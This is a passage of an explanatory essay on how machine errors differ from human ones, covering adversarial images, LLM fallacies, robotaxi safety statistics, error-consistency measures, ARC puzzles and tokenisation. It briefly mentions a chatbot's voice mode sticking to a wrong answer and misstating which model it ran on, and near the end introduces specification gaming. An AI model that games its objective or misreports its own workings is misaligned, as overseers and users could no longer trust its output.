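Buckner also argues in the networks' defence that their classifications may rest on real features of the images. He cites experiments in which networks trained only on adversarial images classified ordinary photographs well. When researchers removed the features that made networks vulnerable, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell. So the networks seem to use patterns that help tell objects apart but that people can't see or don't use. If so, labelling the panda a gibbon is not a random error, but this also explains why a person looking at the panda has no warning of it.

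### Fallacies that a theory of human reasoning predicts

With language models, researchers can test more directly whether machines reason badly in the same way people do. Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) did this in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, using the *erotetic theory of reasoning*. According to this theory, people treat a statement with several alternatives as a question, and are quick to take new information as the answer. Suppose we know that a woman is either quiet and clever, or tall and athletic, and then learn that she is quiet. Many of us would conclude that she is clever, but she could be quiet, tall and athletic without being clever.

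The researchers generated their problems with a program that implements the theory. It started from textbook patterns like this one and altered them at random, for instance by adding a property or a negation. It kept adding premises until the theory predicted that people would draw a definite conclusion that did not follow. They made 400 problems and discarded 17 that failed a check. They put the remaining 383 into everyday English with invented settings, such as an alchemist studying mysterious substances, and asked 38 models what followed, if anything.

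The share of each model's wrong answers that matched the predicted fallacy rose with the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes (ρ = 0.360, p = 0.0265). The share of correct answers, which averaged 40.6 per cent, did not rise with the ratings. Higher-rated models were thus about as likely to be wrong on these problems as lower-rated ones, but their errors were more often the ones the theory predicts for people.

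The order of the premises mattered too, as it does for people, although logically it shouldn't. Reversing the order turned 68 per cent of GPT-4.5's fallacies into correct answers.

The correlation is modest, since a straight line through the ratings accounts for only about 13 per cent of the variation in the share. Richardson and colleagues make no claim about its cause, but mention that stronger models may have learned from more examples of bad human reasoning. They did not test the 383 problems on people, so "human-like" here means predicted by a theory that other researchers had tested on people. The models, none newer than early 2025, are now old. Because the theory predicts a fallacy on every problem used, the study could not show how often models make strange errors on problems that people find easy. The result is still evidence against the idea that models' reasoning errors must become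 more alien as they improve.

### The gaps that remain

The best reply to this argument is that matching the conditions closes only some of the gaps. Firestone himself cites one that stayed open. Researchers trained nine image-recognition networks to judge relations between simple shapes. The networks easily learned to tell whether two shapes touched or whether one enclosed the other, but all nine were at or near chance on whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still no better than chance after a million. The test gave people no obvious advantage, since the pictures were plain, the only answers were "same" and "different", and even ducklings can manage a similar task. These networks are much older than today's models, but the result shows that a difference can remain even in a fair test.

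A fair test also has to be hard enough to expose a false claim of similarity. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), a post on the philosophy blog Error Statistics, discusses the work of Jeffrey Bowers, a critic of Zhou and Firestone's experiments. He and his colleagues call the evidence that networks recognise objects as people do remarkably weak. They want researchers in general to use *severe tests*, which a claim would probably fail if it were false. People could pass the test of choosing between "volcano" and "bagel" without seeing anything like what the network saw, so it was not severe.

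Identical conditions can also favour the machine. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell warns in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that exams written for people rest on assumptions that may not hold for AI. A medical licensing exam can test a small sample of what a doctor should know because a candidate is unlikely to have memorised thousands of similar questions. A language model may have come close to memorising them, so the same score is weaker evidence about how it would treat a patient.

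What counts as fair depends on what we want to know. Lampinen's worked examples were needed to find out whether the models could follow nested grammar at all. But office staff who type in questions without examples will get whatever the models can do without that help, and an error does the same damage there whether the model lacks the ability or only needed examples. The cause matters when the office tries to prevent the next error. A few examples in the prompt were enough for Lampinen's models, but a million did not help the network that couldn't tell same from different.

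## The case that harsher judgement of machines does harm

Whether an odd mistake reveals a gap in a machine's knowledge or only an unfair test, the machine may still make fewer mistakes than the person who would otherwise do the job. Some writers think that is reason enough to use it. In an invented example, a hospital has 10,000 scans to read. Its doctors misread 5 per cent, a program misreads 3 per cent, and every misreading does the same harm. If the hospital rejects the program because its mistakes look absurd, 500 patients get a wrong reading instead of 300. The extra 200 are harmed just as much even if a doctor's mistakes are easier to understand.

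More generally, if people err at rate *p*, the machine errs at rate *q*, and each error does harm *c*, then rejecting the machine over *N* cases adds *N*(*p* − *q*)*c* of harm. When the two rates are equal, this is zero, so a hospital that just prefers doctors does no harm by keeping them. The argument holds only if the machine errs less often on the same cases and its errors are no more harmful.

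People make this case most often about self-driving cars. Defant (2026), in *Driverless Cars and Human Error*, calls the human driver "the control group" and points to the 39,254 people who died on American roads in 2024. The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, argues that a double standard slows the adoption of cars that would prevent some of the deaths in crashes with human drivers. About 115 Americans die in such crashes on an average day, yet when Waymo's driverless taxis stalled during a power cut in San Francisco, they made the local news although nobody was hurt.

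### RAND's model of early and late deployment

In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation, estimated how many deaths such a delay could cause. Their report, *The Enemy of Good*, uses a model that takes its assumptions from the user rather than predicting them. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes these assumptions, which include how fast total driving grows, how safe ordinary cars become, when self-driving cars arrive and how quickly they spread. The user also decides whether the new cars make people travel more, how safe they are at first and later, and whether owners can upgrade them. The model then calculates the deaths in each year with and without self-driving cars.

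RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two scenarios for the United States.

| | Early launch | Late launch |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch, against the average human driver | 10% safer | nearly perfect |
| Cars are nearly perfect (about 90% safer) by | 2035 | 2040 |
| Cars drive 80% of all miles by | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

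The early launch saves about 520,000 more lives, but hardly any of them in the years when the cars are only slightly better than people. If self-driving cars cover 5 per cent of miles and are 10 per cent safer than human drivers, they prevent 0.5 per cent of deaths, or about 185 of the 37,000 in 2016. At 80 per cent of miles and 90 per cent safer, they prevent 72 per cent, or nearly 27,000. The early cars matter because driving on real roads makes them improve faster, and because buyers have had twenty years to switch by 2040.

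Across the 500 combinations of assumptions that Kalra and Groves ran, launching autonomous vehicles early saved more lives than waiting in every case in the long term and in most cases in the near term. Extra travel could explain the near-term exceptions, because a car that is 10 per cent safer per mile still causes more deaths if it leads people to travel more than 11 per cent further. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, the report estimated that not waiting would save thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

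Kalra warned that a public backlash against one crash, even by a relatively safe car, might halt the industry and cost more lives than anything else. She concluded that the right time to launch was probably when the cars were somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". So on her own account, harsh judgement of machines may do harm, but it is also a reason not to launch them too early. RAND disclosed that her husband was president of Nuro, a robotics start-up, and stated that neither he nor his companies had influenced the work.

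The figures describe the choice as it looked in 2017 and should not be read as a forecast for today. Nobody could buy a driverless car in 2020, and most of those now on the road are company-run taxis in selected cities. According to figures Slotkin gives, Waymo's cars have 94 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers on the same roads. That is a bigger improvement than the one RAND called nearly perfect. RAND's question about cars that are barely better than people now applies mainly to newcomers with less of a safety record.

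### How safe people say the cars must be

*Psychological roadblocks to the adoption of self-driving vehicles* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2017) listed overreaction to accidents among the obstacles. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) then measured how safe people require self-driving cars to be. The first survey analysed answers from 1,745 Americans in a nationally representative sample. Half gave the minimum safety they would require before riding in a self-driving taxi, and the other half did the same for a human taxi driver with a known safety record. The scale ran from 0 (as many accidents as the average driver) to 100 (no accidents).

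Only 11 per cent of respondents would ride in a self-driving car that was 10 per cent safer than the average driver, the level at which RAND's early scenario begins. At both 75 and 90 per cent safer, fewer respondents would accept the self-driving car than an equally safe human driver.

The respondents also rated their own driving, and the median answer was that 66 per cent of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. Those who thought more highly of their own driving demanded more of the car. This scale did not let anyone claim to be worse than average, so a second survey asked 896 people what percentage of American drivers they were safer than. The median answer was 76, though in an accurate group it would be 50. Respondents again mostly held the car to a higher standard than a human driver. A few enthusiasts were more lenient towards the car. Nineteen people were willing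 to ride in a self-driving car that ranked among the very worst drivers, while one was willing to ride with a human driver that bad.

*Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Nees, in which most people again rated themselves above average, and a 2020 experiment in which being as safe as human drivers was far from enough to make self-driving cars acceptable. *Derivation of harmonised high-level safety requirements for self-driving cars using railway experience* cites a survey whose respondents expected driverless cars to be four to five times safer than human-driven ones. If that means accidents per mile, they expected 75 to 80 per cent fewer.

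To test whether people's inflated view of their own driving caused these demands, Shariff and colleagues had half of 1,925 online workers first read about people's tendency to overrate themselves. Those workers rated their own driving at the 61st percentile on average, compared with the 73rd for the others. They also demanded less of human drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars were not detectably lower. Across the whole study, people wanted a human driver safer than 68 per cent of drivers and a self-driving car safer than 79 per cent. Overconfidence therefore seems to explain less of the demand than the first two surveys suggested.

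All these answers are about imaginary rides, and Shariff and colleagues warn that real behaviour could differ substantially. The wording of the second survey may also have confused people, since its examples explained "10% safer" as a lower risk of dying, while its scale used a rank among drivers. Most importantly, none of the three studies told people what the car's accidents would look like, so we can't tell from them whether people hold machines to a higher standard than humans because machine errors are strange.

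Some of these refusals may be sensible. Suppose 10 drivers out of 100 are reckless and have six crashes each in a decade, while the other 90 have one each. That makes 150 crashes, an average of 1.5 per driver, so 90 of the 100 really are safer than average. A car that is 10 per cent safer than average has 1.35 crashes. If everyone switched to it, the total would fall to 135, but the careful drivers would crash 35 per cent more often than before. If only the reckless drivers switched, the total would fall to about 104. A careful driver therefore has good reason to turn down such a car, and in this example it is better for everyone that they do, but the reckless drivers probably think they are careful too.

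Other preferences are harder to defend. Shariff and colleagues describe experiments by Koehler and Gershoff on *betrayal aversion*, a particular dislike of being harmed by something meant to protect us. People chose a vaccine with a 2 per cent chance of not working over one with a 1 per cent chance of not working and a 0.01 per cent chance of causing harm. Out of 10,000 people, the first vaccine leaves 200 unprotected, while the second leaves 100 unprotected and harms one. Unless that one harm is much worse than the disease, people are accepting a much greater overall risk to avoid a kind of failure they dislike, which is what defenders of self-driving cars complain about.

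### Is the error rate really lower?

Critics often dispute the premise that driverless cars are safer, rather than the reasoning that follows from it. Road deaths are so rare per mile that measuring their rate takes an enormous amount of driving. Defant gives the American rate as 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would average about three deaths in 250 million miles, and its chance of having none would be *e*⁻³, or about 5 per cent. We would need about that many miles without a death to be fairly confident that the fleet was safer at all.

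Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, calculated that a test of this sort would take more than 12 years with 100 cars driving day and night, but only six weeks with 10,000. She inferred that widespread use would be the true test, and that standards might be so strict that the cars never came into widespread use.

Injuries are more common than deaths, so injury rates can be compared sooner, but the comparison can still mislead. *Limitations of Robotaxi Safety Claims with Phil Koopman* (2026), a podcast episode with an engineer who specialises in robotaxi safety, lists several problems. The software changes as the cars accumulate miles, remote operators help the cars, and a taxi driving empty has nobody on board to injure. Tsipursky (2026), in *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, adds that a car may be safer than a person on an average road under normal conditions and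 still perform badly in unruly ones. These are good reasons to check the figures, but they no longer apply if the error rate is lower wherever the cars will drive.

### Who bears the harm that remains

Average risk can fall while some people's risk rises. Koopman (2024) notes that deaths per mile differ by a factor of 3.4 between American states, so a car slightly safer than the national average could easily be more dangerous than the drivers in the safest states. He also wants no group, such as children, disabled pedestrians or cyclists, to face a higher risk than before. Koopman and Widen therefore treat a lower total risk as only one of several conditions for acceptable safety. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* gives an extreme example of a result that probably no one would find acceptable: total deaths fall by 30,000, but many more schoolchildren die.

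This objection applies even when the overall error rate is lower, because it is about how the remaining errors are distributed. A defender can answer that the 30,000 people saved also matter, and that the company should correct how its cars behave near schools while they continue to save lives elsewhere. The objection no longer applies if every group's risk falls. Slotkin reports that Waymo's figures show large reductions in risk for pedestrians and cyclists too, though categories this broad could hide an increase for a smaller group.

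A related worry is that passengers choose to ride in driverless taxis, but pedestrians have not agreed to the risk. Koopman (2023), in *Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, told Congress that companies have significant incentives to cut corners at other road users' expense. But pedestrians never agreed to human drivers either, and it is hard to see what they lose if the replacement is less likely to hit them. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* reports a 2018 study in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed self-driving cars more favourably than regular drivers did. Lack of consent seems a fair reason to hold driverless cars to a higher standard while nobody knows how large the new risk is, but it is a weak one once we know that the risk is smaller for the people exposed to it.

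Even then, a good average does not excuse a particular piece of bad driving. Thirty years of careful driving do not excuse someone who runs a red light, and Koopman thinks robotaxi companies should be treated the same way. He asks whether a human driver who did the same thing would have been negligent, and considers fleet statistics irrelevant to that question. *Five Rules of the Road for Automated Vehicle Success* applies the same standard to reckless driving that does not cause a crash. In a discussion with a reader, Koopman concedes that judging robotaxis incident by incident is not optimal on purely utilitarian grounds, but he expects society to insist on it. Robotaxis can be judged both by individual incidents and by their average, since a court can hold a company liable for a negligent crash without deciding that its cars should leave the road.

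### Whether strictness makes machines safer

In RAND's model, the cars improve by driving. Koopman puts more weight on what companies have a reason to improve. Koopman's *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes* gives the example of a safety record that omits crashes in which the robotaxi was not at fault. A company judged on that record has less reason to teach its cars to avoid crashes caused by other people's mistakes. By the same reasoning, if the public dismissed strange errors because the cars were safe on average, companies would have less reason to remove them.

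Invented numbers can illustrate the two views. Suppose that human drivers would kill 1,000 people a year on certain roads, and that a car 10 per cent safer could replace them all now. Keeping it out for a year leads to 100 more deaths. If the pressure makes the car 20 per cent safer than human drivers by the time it arrives, it then saves 200 lives a year instead of 100, which makes up for the delay after one more year. If the car would have improved just as much on the road, the delay causes 100 deaths without saving any lives later.

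Strictness can therefore be worthwhile even when the machine is already safer than people, but this argument supports investigating the machine's errors much more strongly than refusing to use it. A regulator who orders a software fix after a strange crash can improve the whole fleet while most of it keeps running. A passenger who switches back to a more dangerous human driver after the same crash also puts some pressure on the company, but takes on more risk.

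## Whether people and machines fail on the same items

A driverless car's crash is strange if human drivers would have avoided it in the same situation. This is hard to check on the road, since no two drivers meet exactly the same traffic. It is much easier with photographs and puzzles, because researchers can give people and machines identical items and compare which ones each gets wrong.

### Measuring shared errors

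Two good test-takers agree on most items because both are usually right, so counting their agreements shows little about whether they fail on the same items. Error consistency corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. In *Beyond accuracy: quantifying trial-by-trial behaviour of CNNs and humans*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) took the formula from the social sciences, where it measures how far two raters agree.

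Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of items that two test-takers get right. If their errors had nothing to do with each other, both would be right on a share p₁p₂ of the items and both wrong on a share (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). The agreement we should expect by chance is therefore

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

The observed agreement, c_obs, is the share of items on which they really are both right or both wrong. Error consistency, written κ (kappa), is

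κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

It is 0 if the two agree as often as chance predicts, negative if they agree less often, and 1 if they are right and wrong on exactly the same items.

Suppose a person and a network see the same 200 images. The person gets 75 per cent right, the network gets 54 per cent right, and they agree on 120.

| | Expected by chance | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81 | 89 |
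| Only the person right | 69 | 61 |
| Only the network right | 27 | 19 |
| Both wrong | 23 | 31 |

Chance alone would produce agreement on 104 of the 200 images, so c_exp is 0.52. The observed agreement is on 120 images, so c_obs is 0.60. That gives κ = 0.08 / 0.48, or about 0.17. The accuracies are averages from one of Geirhos and colleagues' experiments, but the figure of 120 is invented.

Sources A and B from the table of 100 test items were each right 90 per cent of the time and shared no errors. Their κ is −0.11, the lowest possible at those accuracies. Accuracy can also set an upper limit on κ. The person above is right on 42 more images than the network, so they must disagree on at least 42, and κ cannot exceed 0.56 even if the network gets every image wrong that the person does.

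The measure ignores which wrong answers the person and the network give. If the person calls a cat a dog and the network calls it a truck, they count as agreeing. A high κ also does not prove that two systems work the same way. Two sorting programs, for example, can use different methods and always return the same list.

### Sixteen networks and a few people

Geirhos and colleagues tested sixteen *convolutional neural networks* (CNNs), the standard image recognisers at the time. A CNN detects small patterns in an image and combines them into larger ones. All sixteen were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

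People and networks recognised about 96 per cent of ordinary photographs, which left few errors to compare, so most of the study used altered images. These were 160 line drawings, 160 black silhouettes and 1,280 *cue-conflict* images, which combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair.

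On the cue-conflict images, the average κ was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a widely used network. Agreement with people was also close to chance on the line drawings. More accurate networks agreed more with people on the silhouettes but somewhat less on ordinary photographs.

AlexNet, a network from 2012, had a κ of 0.080 with people on the cue-conflict images, slightly higher than that of its far more accurate successor, ResNet-50. CORnet-S had a κ of only 0.066 with people, although its designers modelled it on the primate visual system. Its κ with ResNet-50 was 0.711, so its pattern of errors was much more like another network's than like a person's.

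This was typical. On all three kinds of altered image, networks agreed with one another more than people did. The highest κ, 0.793, was between two networks of different designs, one with 18 layers and the other with 121.

The networks in that study were less accurate than people on the altered images, but Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023) found in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* that more accurate classifiers also differed from people in their mistakes. They used small photographs of animals and vehicles, which human labellers classified correctly about 82 per cent of the time and thirteen kinds of classifier 84.5 to 90 per cent of the time. The classifiers shared more mistakes with one another than with people, even though they had learned from the labellers' answers, mistakes included. This was also true when the researchers trained them on different sets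 of human labels.

Liu and colleagues also sorted the images by difficulty. Images that people took a long time to label, or disagreed about, were harder for the classifiers too. But images on which the classifiers had low confidence were only slightly harder for people. Someone supervising such a classifier can therefore treat their own hesitation as a sign that it may be wrong, but many of the images that are hard for the classifier won't make them hesitate.

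### Texture and shape

Much of this difference comes from the cues the networks rely on. In ordinary photographs, an elephant's skin and outline nearly always appear together, so a network can learn to recognise elephants from either. A CNN builds its answer from small patches, and a small patch is enough to identify the skin, whereas people rely more on the outline.

Judging by shape and judging by texture give the same answers until an experimenter makes the two conflict. If "cat" is the right answer for a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, a person will mostly err when the outline is hard to see, and the network when the skin is especially distinctive. These needn't be the same images, so κ can be close to zero. Reliance on texture resembles the asthma rule that models learned from pneumonia records, since both work well as long as new cases resemble the training data.

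However, texture can't be the whole explanation. Line drawings and silhouettes both remove it, but agreement with people was near chance on the drawings and higher on the silhouettes.

### A scale of human difficulty

A comparison of errors can also depend on how badly the researchers distort the images. A network might seem more human-like on blurred images than on noisy ones only because the blur was milder. To address this, Xu and colleagues placed every distortion on a single scale based on how much it lowered people's accuracy.

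They first converted each accuracy *a* to ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)), which spreads out scores close to 100 per cent. The score for a distortion is

Δ = (mean for distorted images − mean for undistorted images) / *s*,

where *s* is the standard deviation of the converted scores on undistorted images. For example, suppose people recognise 90 per cent of undistorted images and 70 per cent of blurred ones. The converted scores are about 2.2 and 0.85. If *s* is 0.3, the blur gets a score of −4.5, and any kind of noise with the same score is equally hard for people.

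A statistical model then sorted the distortions into four groups by difficulty: hardly any, mild, severe and extreme. Xu and colleagues left the extreme group out of their rankings of models because people were only guessing at those distortions, and guesses reveal nothing about how people see.

The researchers tested 31 models of three kinds: CNNs; *vision transformers*, which can relate distant parts of an image from the start; and *vision-language models*, which learn from images paired with text. The vision-language models were CLIP and BLIP types, which match pictures to words or caption them, rather than chatbots. For each model, the researchers divided its agreement with people by people's agreement with each other. They measured agreement both by whether a model and a person, or two people, failed on the same images and by whether they gave the same wrong labels.

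Under mild distortion, vision-language models and CNNs failed more like people than vision transformers did, although vision transformers were usually more accurate than CNNs on undistorted images. Under severe distortion, vision transformers failed about as much like people as vision-language models did, and CNNs failed least like people. With heavy blur or noise, the CNNs' κ with people was close to zero.

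Reliance on texture could explain why the CNNs fell so far. Mild distortion leaves both texture and shape fairly intact, so a CNN can reach the same answer as a person in a different way. Severe blur destroys fine texture, which leaves a CNN with little information it can use. Xu and colleagues suggest that learning from text makes the confusions of vision-language models more like people's, but they could not separate the effect of a model's design from that of its training.

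Overall, no model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other. Under mild distortion, when a model and a person both mislabeled an image, some models were almost as likely as another person to give the same wrong label. They matched people less closely on which images they got wrong. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because only four people saw each distortion, but it appeared across many distortions.

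Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, tested nine models released between 2017 and 2025, the latest being GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. The models described each of 200 images in one sentence, and half of the images were film scenes with complicated social situations. The older models made some very odd errors. One mistook a doorway for a mirror, and also reported a frisbee in a scene that had none. The recent models' descriptions were about as good as the best human ones and had almost no errors of this sort.

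The researchers also blacked out a third of each image at a time and measured how much the description changed. Even the recent models sometimes depended on different parts of a scene than people did. This fault harmed their descriptions less than any other in the study. So a model can describe a scene much as a person would while relying on different evidence, as a CNN does when it recognises an elephant by its skin. The study did not measure whether people and models failed on the same images.

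### The rule behind a wrong answer

LeGris and colleagues used coloured-grid puzzles from ARC, a well-known test of abstract reasoning. The solver has to apply the rule behind the examples by drawing a whole new grid, so a wrong answer reveals more about how someone arrived at it than a wrong label on a photograph does.

The researchers first discarded wrong answers that were only a cell or two off, since those were probably slips of the mouse. To work out what rule might lie behind each remaining wrong answer, they gave an LLM the answer and a short program that carries out the correct rule, and asked it to change a few lines so that the program would produce the wrong answer. They made fifteen attempts for each different answer and kept only the changed programs that produced it when run.

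In one puzzle, the solver should colour the least common shape red and the others blue. People's most frequent wrong answer matched a program that coloured the rightmost shape red. That rule fits the first two examples but not the third.

The method reproduced 49.1 per cent of people's 7,402 wrong attempts. It reproduced a slightly larger share of the LLMs' errors, with 51.5 per cent for Qwen3.5-27B and between 54.4 and 62.8 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B, depending on how much reasoning the researchers let it do. A program that gives the same answer as a person may not be the rule the person had in mind, and the method often found two or more programs for one answer. Still, about half of the errors by both people and LLMs could have come from a small change to the correct rule.

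People and models both oversimplified. On the half of the puzzles with human-written solutions, the programs behind people's errors were 19.1 per cent shorter than the correct ones. Some of that difference came from the method, which could shorten a program but not lengthen it. When the researchers ran the same procedure on correct answers, the programs were only 5.2 per cent shorter. Models' errors also gave shorter programs than correct answers did, by 11.9 per cent for Qwen and 29.3 per cent for GPT-OSS at its lowest effort. When GPT-OSS reasoned for longer, its accuracy rose from 25 to 72 per cent and the rules behind its remaining errors became less simple.

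Both people and models also settled for partial explanations. About 21 per cent of the human errors that the method reproduced came from a rule that fitted some of the examples but not all. For models, this share rose with accuracy, from 20 per cent for GPT-OSS at low effort to 40 per cent for Qwen. A few wrong answers, 1.7 per cent of people's and 6.7 per cent of Qwen's, matched a rule that fitted every example, so they arguably should not count as errors. The figures for people cover many more puzzles than those for models, so they are better evidence that both groups do this than of which does it more.

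The researchers then trained classifiers to tell human errors from LLM errors using the operations in the fitted programs. Given one human error and one LLM error on the same puzzle, the classifiers would rank the LLM's error as more machine-like about 65 to 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For models less accurate than people, the figure was 68 to 77 per cent. For the two models more accurate than people, it was 57 to 63 per cent, which was not reliably better than guessing.

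These classifiers compared only how often each operation appeared, on 56 puzzles, so a better one might have found more. LLM errors more often involved needless arithmetic, such as doubling a number, while people more often left out a step of drawing or colouring.

People and models differed much more in which puzzles they failed. The correlation between people's success rates on individual puzzles and a model's was only 0.30 to 0.34. Between models it was 0.49 to 0.82, though partly because three of the four were GPT-OSS at different levels of effort. Someone might easily mistake a strong model's wrong grid for a person's, but would have had trouble predicting which puzzle the model would get wrong. Richardson and colleagues also found a resemblance in the kind of error, with higher-rated models' mistakes more often matching fallacies predicted for people.

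### Letters and tokens

Some LLM errors look strange because the model receives text in a different form from the one its user sees. A program first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number. Different companies' systems cut text in different places. According to *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026), the word *antidisestablishmentarianism* is nine tokens for Claude and five for Gemini or Grok. A person can count the letters in a word by looking at them, but a model has to have learned how each token is spelled.

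In September 2026, a video spread online of ChatGPT's voice mode saying that "seventeen" has three e's, and still saying so after spelling the word correctly. Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*, reports that the voice mode claimed to be running on GPT-6, but an OpenAI employee said it used an older model.

A model that reads text as tokens could still learn to count letters. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that the number of e's in a text is the sum of the e's in its tokens. If "seventeen" were split into "seven" and "teen", a model that had learned that each contains two e's would only need to add two and two. Tokens therefore explain why letter counting is harder for a model than for a person, but not why a particular model hasn't learned to do it.

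Many older models did not make the kind of errors people make. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), small open models such as LLaMA-3.2 and Qwen-2.5 counted correctly about as often as they would have by guessing (33 per cent). The Qwen and Gemma models nearly always gave the same number, usually 1. A person who found counting hard would still give bigger numbers for longer words.

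*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. When the models had to count the characters in an English word without reasoning first, accuracy fell from 97.7 per cent for words of one token to 46.2 per cent for words of six or more tokens. When they reasoned first, it fell from 100 to 75 per cent.

Words with more tokens also tend to be longer, which would make counting harder for anyone. Random strings of the same lengths as the words provide better evidence. Tokenisers cut random strings into smaller pieces, averaging 1.9 characters per token compared with 3.2 for English, so each token hides fewer letters. The tests found 25 statistically clear differences between words and random strings, and the random strings were easier in 23. People would probably not find meaningless strings easier to count than words.

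The largest models in the study counted well. Within one family, Qwen3.5, accuracy rose from 69.8 to 95.8 per cent as the models grew from 2 to 27 billion parameters. But none scored above 6.75 per cent at extracting the passage between two given character positions in a long document. Most people would probably lose count too, so this failure may not be so strange.

Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026) argue in *SubTokenTest* that letter-counting errors matter because the same weakness affects practical work, such as reading a table or a map made of typed characters.

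### The pull of common text

Odd errors also arise from how often something appears in the training text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned in *Embers of Autoregression* that because LLMs first learn to predict text from the internet, they should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant.

GPT-4 was more accurate when the correct answer was a likely sequence of words. On a simple cipher that required moving every letter back a fixed number of places in the alphabet, it decoded 51 per cent of messages when the answer was likely, but only 13 per cent when it was unlikely. It correctly reversed the order of a list of words 97 per cent of the time when the result was a likely sentence, and 53 per cent of the time when it was not. When asked to count 29 letters, it said 30, which is a much more common number in ordinary text.

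Familiar versions of a task were easier too. A cipher that shifts letters by 13 places is more than a hundred times as common online as one that shifts them by 12. In one example with a shift of 13, GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence about something not having been planned from the beginning. With a shift of 12, it decoded the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

One way to picture this is that the model combines its count of the letters with how common each number is in text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the count makes 29 twice as likely as 30, but 30 is five times as common in text. Then 30 is favored by five to two. If a more reliable count made 29 a hundred times as likely, the model would answer 29 even though 30 is more common.

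This resembles the pull that Reason says leads people to call the white of an egg the yolk, but it takes over in different places. A person who loses track of a cipher would probably produce gibberish or give up. GPT-4 instead wrote a fluent sentence about something else, which a reader without the original would have no reason to doubt.

A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1, an early model that OpenAI had trained to reason before answering. It did much better, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 92 per cent for the most likely answers to 47 per cent for the least likely. The rarity of a task now mattered much less. When asked to form an acronym, for instance, o1 was almost perfect whether it had to use the first letter of each word or the second. Differences reappeared on harder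 tasks, such as sorting words that all began with the same letter, which o1 found more difficult in reverse alphabetical order than in alphabetical order.

Both models are now old, but *FreqBLiMP* (2026) found a related effect when it asked models to judge whether sentences were grammatical. On one kind of passive sentence, average accuracy fell from 91.4 per cent with common words to 76.2 per cent with the rarest, although some other constructions were hardly affected. The models tested were base models, trained only to predict text, so they should show the effect most strongly.

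*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) tested eight models on probability problems. Average accuracy was 96 per cent on standard exercises and 59 per cent on problems chosen because the intuitive answer is wrong. Accuracy fell by over 20 per cent when the researchers disguised a problem's familiar wording, which is consistent with the models relying partly on having seen that wording before.

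The strongest models of late 2026 are much better at simple tasks but still not perfectly reliable. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind exam that measures how often models get easy questions right every time. The best model scored 92.4 per cent, so it failed at least once on roughly one easy question in thirteen. We cannot tell from a score like this whether tokens, rare text or something else caused the failures.

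### Whether errors converge as models improve

Greater accuracy alone has not made image-recognition models fail on the same images as people. AlexNet agreed with people about as much as far more accurate networks did, and vision transformers were more accurate than CNNs but failed less like people when images were mildly distorted. Learning from text seems to have helped more. The results for reasoning are more mixed. On the ARC puzzles, stronger models' wrong rules were harder to distinguish from people's, but the models still tended to fail on different puzzles than people did. Errors caused by tokens and rare text have become less common, though there is little evidence that the remaining ones have become more like human errors.

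Convergence becomes harder to measure as models improve. Suppose a person and a model each get 99 per cent of 1,000 items right, so each makes ten errors. If they have no errors in common, κ is −0.01, about the level expected by chance. If they share three, κ is 0.29, close to the agreement between two people on the cue-conflict images. A few ambiguous questions or careless clicks could account for those three shared errors. To compare people with the best models, researchers need either items hard enough that both often fail or many more easy ones.

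## Answers that follow the instruction and defeat its purpose

Whoever labels a photograph or writes a puzzle decides in advance what counts as a right answer, but everyday instructions leave most of what a person wants unsaid. A machine can therefore follow an instruction literally and still be of no use.

A machine can follow an instruction and defeat its purpose in two ways. It may overlook an unstated condition that the goal depends on, as MYCIN did with its cholera patient. Or it may score well on its stated objective in a way its designer did not want, which researchers call *specification gaming*. The two errors can look equally foolish. But a reminder may help a machine that overlooked a condition, whereas one that has learned to exploit a score is already doing well by the only standard its training used.

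### The car wash question

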